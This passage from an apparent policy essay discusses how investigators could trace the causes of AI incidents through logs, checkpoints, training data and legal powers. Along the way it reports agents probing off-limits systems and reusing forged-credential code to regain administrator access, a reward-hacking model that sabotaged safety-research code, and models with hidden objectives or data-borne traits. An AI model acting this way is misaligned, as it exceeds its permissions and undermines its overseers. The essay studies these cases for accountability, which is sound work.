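That is good evidence for the value of full access, but it comes from one model and four teams. The successful teams were also helped by documents in the training data that openly described the scorers' preferences. A real developer's data would rarely contain such documents. Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI investigator, which found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many investigations.

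*AuditBench* (2026) extended this kind of test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its AI investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model, while tools that examined the model's internal workings helped less. Full access may therefore add little until investigators have better methods for using it.

In 2025 Ortega wrote that interpretability tools could not reliably explain why a model produced a particular output. He recommended access to a model's internals mainly to speed up tests from the outside. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers the same year, traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

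Investigators could also search the training data and miss the cause. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists contained nothing recognisable about owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models. An investigator would therefore need to know which model generated the data, as well as what the data contained.

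Reward scores can mislead too. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that Anthropic researchers trained on real programming tasks that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage safety-research code 12% of the time. The researchers compared checkpoints and found that this wider misbehaviour rose sharply just as the model learned to cheat.

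The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that told the model cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Someone who examined only the reward scores would have seen successful cheating in both runs and no reason for the difference. They could identify the effect of the instruction because they were able to train the model again.

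For the Hugging Face attack, investigators could similarly repeat part of the training without the runs that rewarded agents for probing off-limits systems. Repeating only the later stages would cost less than training a model from scratch. They could also use a smaller model, but it might not behave like the original.

### Harder catastrophes

Suppose someone downloads an openly released model, modifies it and uses it to attack a power grid. Investigators can download the original parameters, but the model's developer has no logs of the attack. The best evidence would be on the attacker's computer or a rented server, so a search warrant or an order to the server's host would be more useful than a subpoena to the developer. If investigators recovered the modified model, they could compare it with the original to see what the attacker had changed. If the attacker had wiped everything, investigators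 might have only the damage to study.

When several agents interact, the cause may not appear in any single transcript. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent.

Agents can also affect other agents that run later. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found material left by earlier agents, including code for forging login credentials. They used it to regain administrator access to the software server. An investigator who studied only the second model's training would not learn how its agents got those tools.

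OpenAI and Hugging Face could match their evidence because the same revoked credentials, server name and outside account appeared in both investigations. If an incident involved agents from five companies, investigators would need compatible logs from all five, with timestamps accurate enough to put events in order.

Evidence held by a developer abroad can take months to obtain. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for electronic evidence. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask one another to preserve data for at least 60 days while they prepare a full request. China is not a member, and its Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

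After an accident involving a Chinese developer's model, American investigators might have to rely on the model's outputs and whatever the victims had recorded. If the developer had published the model's parameters, as several Chinese companies do, the investigators could at least test the model themselves.

### Which legal powers reach each layer of cause

| Layer | Main evidence | Powers that can reach it | What else investigators need |
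|---|---|---|---|
| Management decisions | Messages, risk assessments, testimony | Subpoenas, grand juries, discovery, accident-board interviews | A way to deal with claims of privilege |
| Containment and monitoring | Network settings, access records, alerts | Subpoenas, warrants, discovery, regulatory inspection | Early preservation and security engineers |
| Model behaviour | Transcripts and the model itself | Subpoenas for transcripts; regulatory evaluation, court-ordered testing or consent to run the model | Computing power, the original settings and recorded replies from other systems |
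| Training | Checkpoints, data, reward scores, training code | Subpoenas, warrants or discovery for copies; testing powers or consent for experiments | Much more computing power and people who understand the developer's methods |

Existing powers may be enough for the first two layers, because a prosecutor can put a manager under oath and a security engineer can often reconstruct an intrusion from surviving logs. For high-risk systems, the AI Act's rule against altering a system without first telling the authorities could help preserve those logs.

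A prosecutor, plaintiff or accident board that subpoenaed a checkpoint would still need the means to study it. The August review used about $400,000 worth of computing even without that kind of access. Investigators would need either a budget for their own experiments or an enforceable order that the developer run experiments they had designed, while their own experts watched.

### An exercise to test outside investigators

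A developer could test how well outsiders reconstruct incidents by staging some in an isolated environment. Its researchers might create a dozen incidents with known causes, such as a badly designed reward, poisoned data, a wrong network setting or an alert that staff ignored. Some incidents should have several causes, and some should involve no attack or planted fault, so that the organisers could count false alarms. A neutral body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep the record of the true causes.

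Different outside teams would investigate the same incidents with output-only, partial or full access. Some teams would receive only the last 30 days of logs. Each team would name the causes, say how confident it was, and predict how a given repair would change the system's behaviour. The organisers would then make the repair and run the system again. They could measure how often each kind of access led to the right cause, and whether the teams' confidence was justified. Twelve incidents would be too few to estimate success rates precisely, but enough to reveal a large difference between full and output-only access.

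Planted causes may be easier to find than natural ones, so the researchers should also test an explanation of a real incident. For the Hugging Face attack, an outside team could name the training runs it thought responsible. Under strict containment, OpenAI could then train two versions of the model from a checkpoint saved before those runs, one with the runs and one without. It could give both versions the same hacking test many times, including the impossible tasks. If both tried to break out about equally often, the team would have named the wrong cause.
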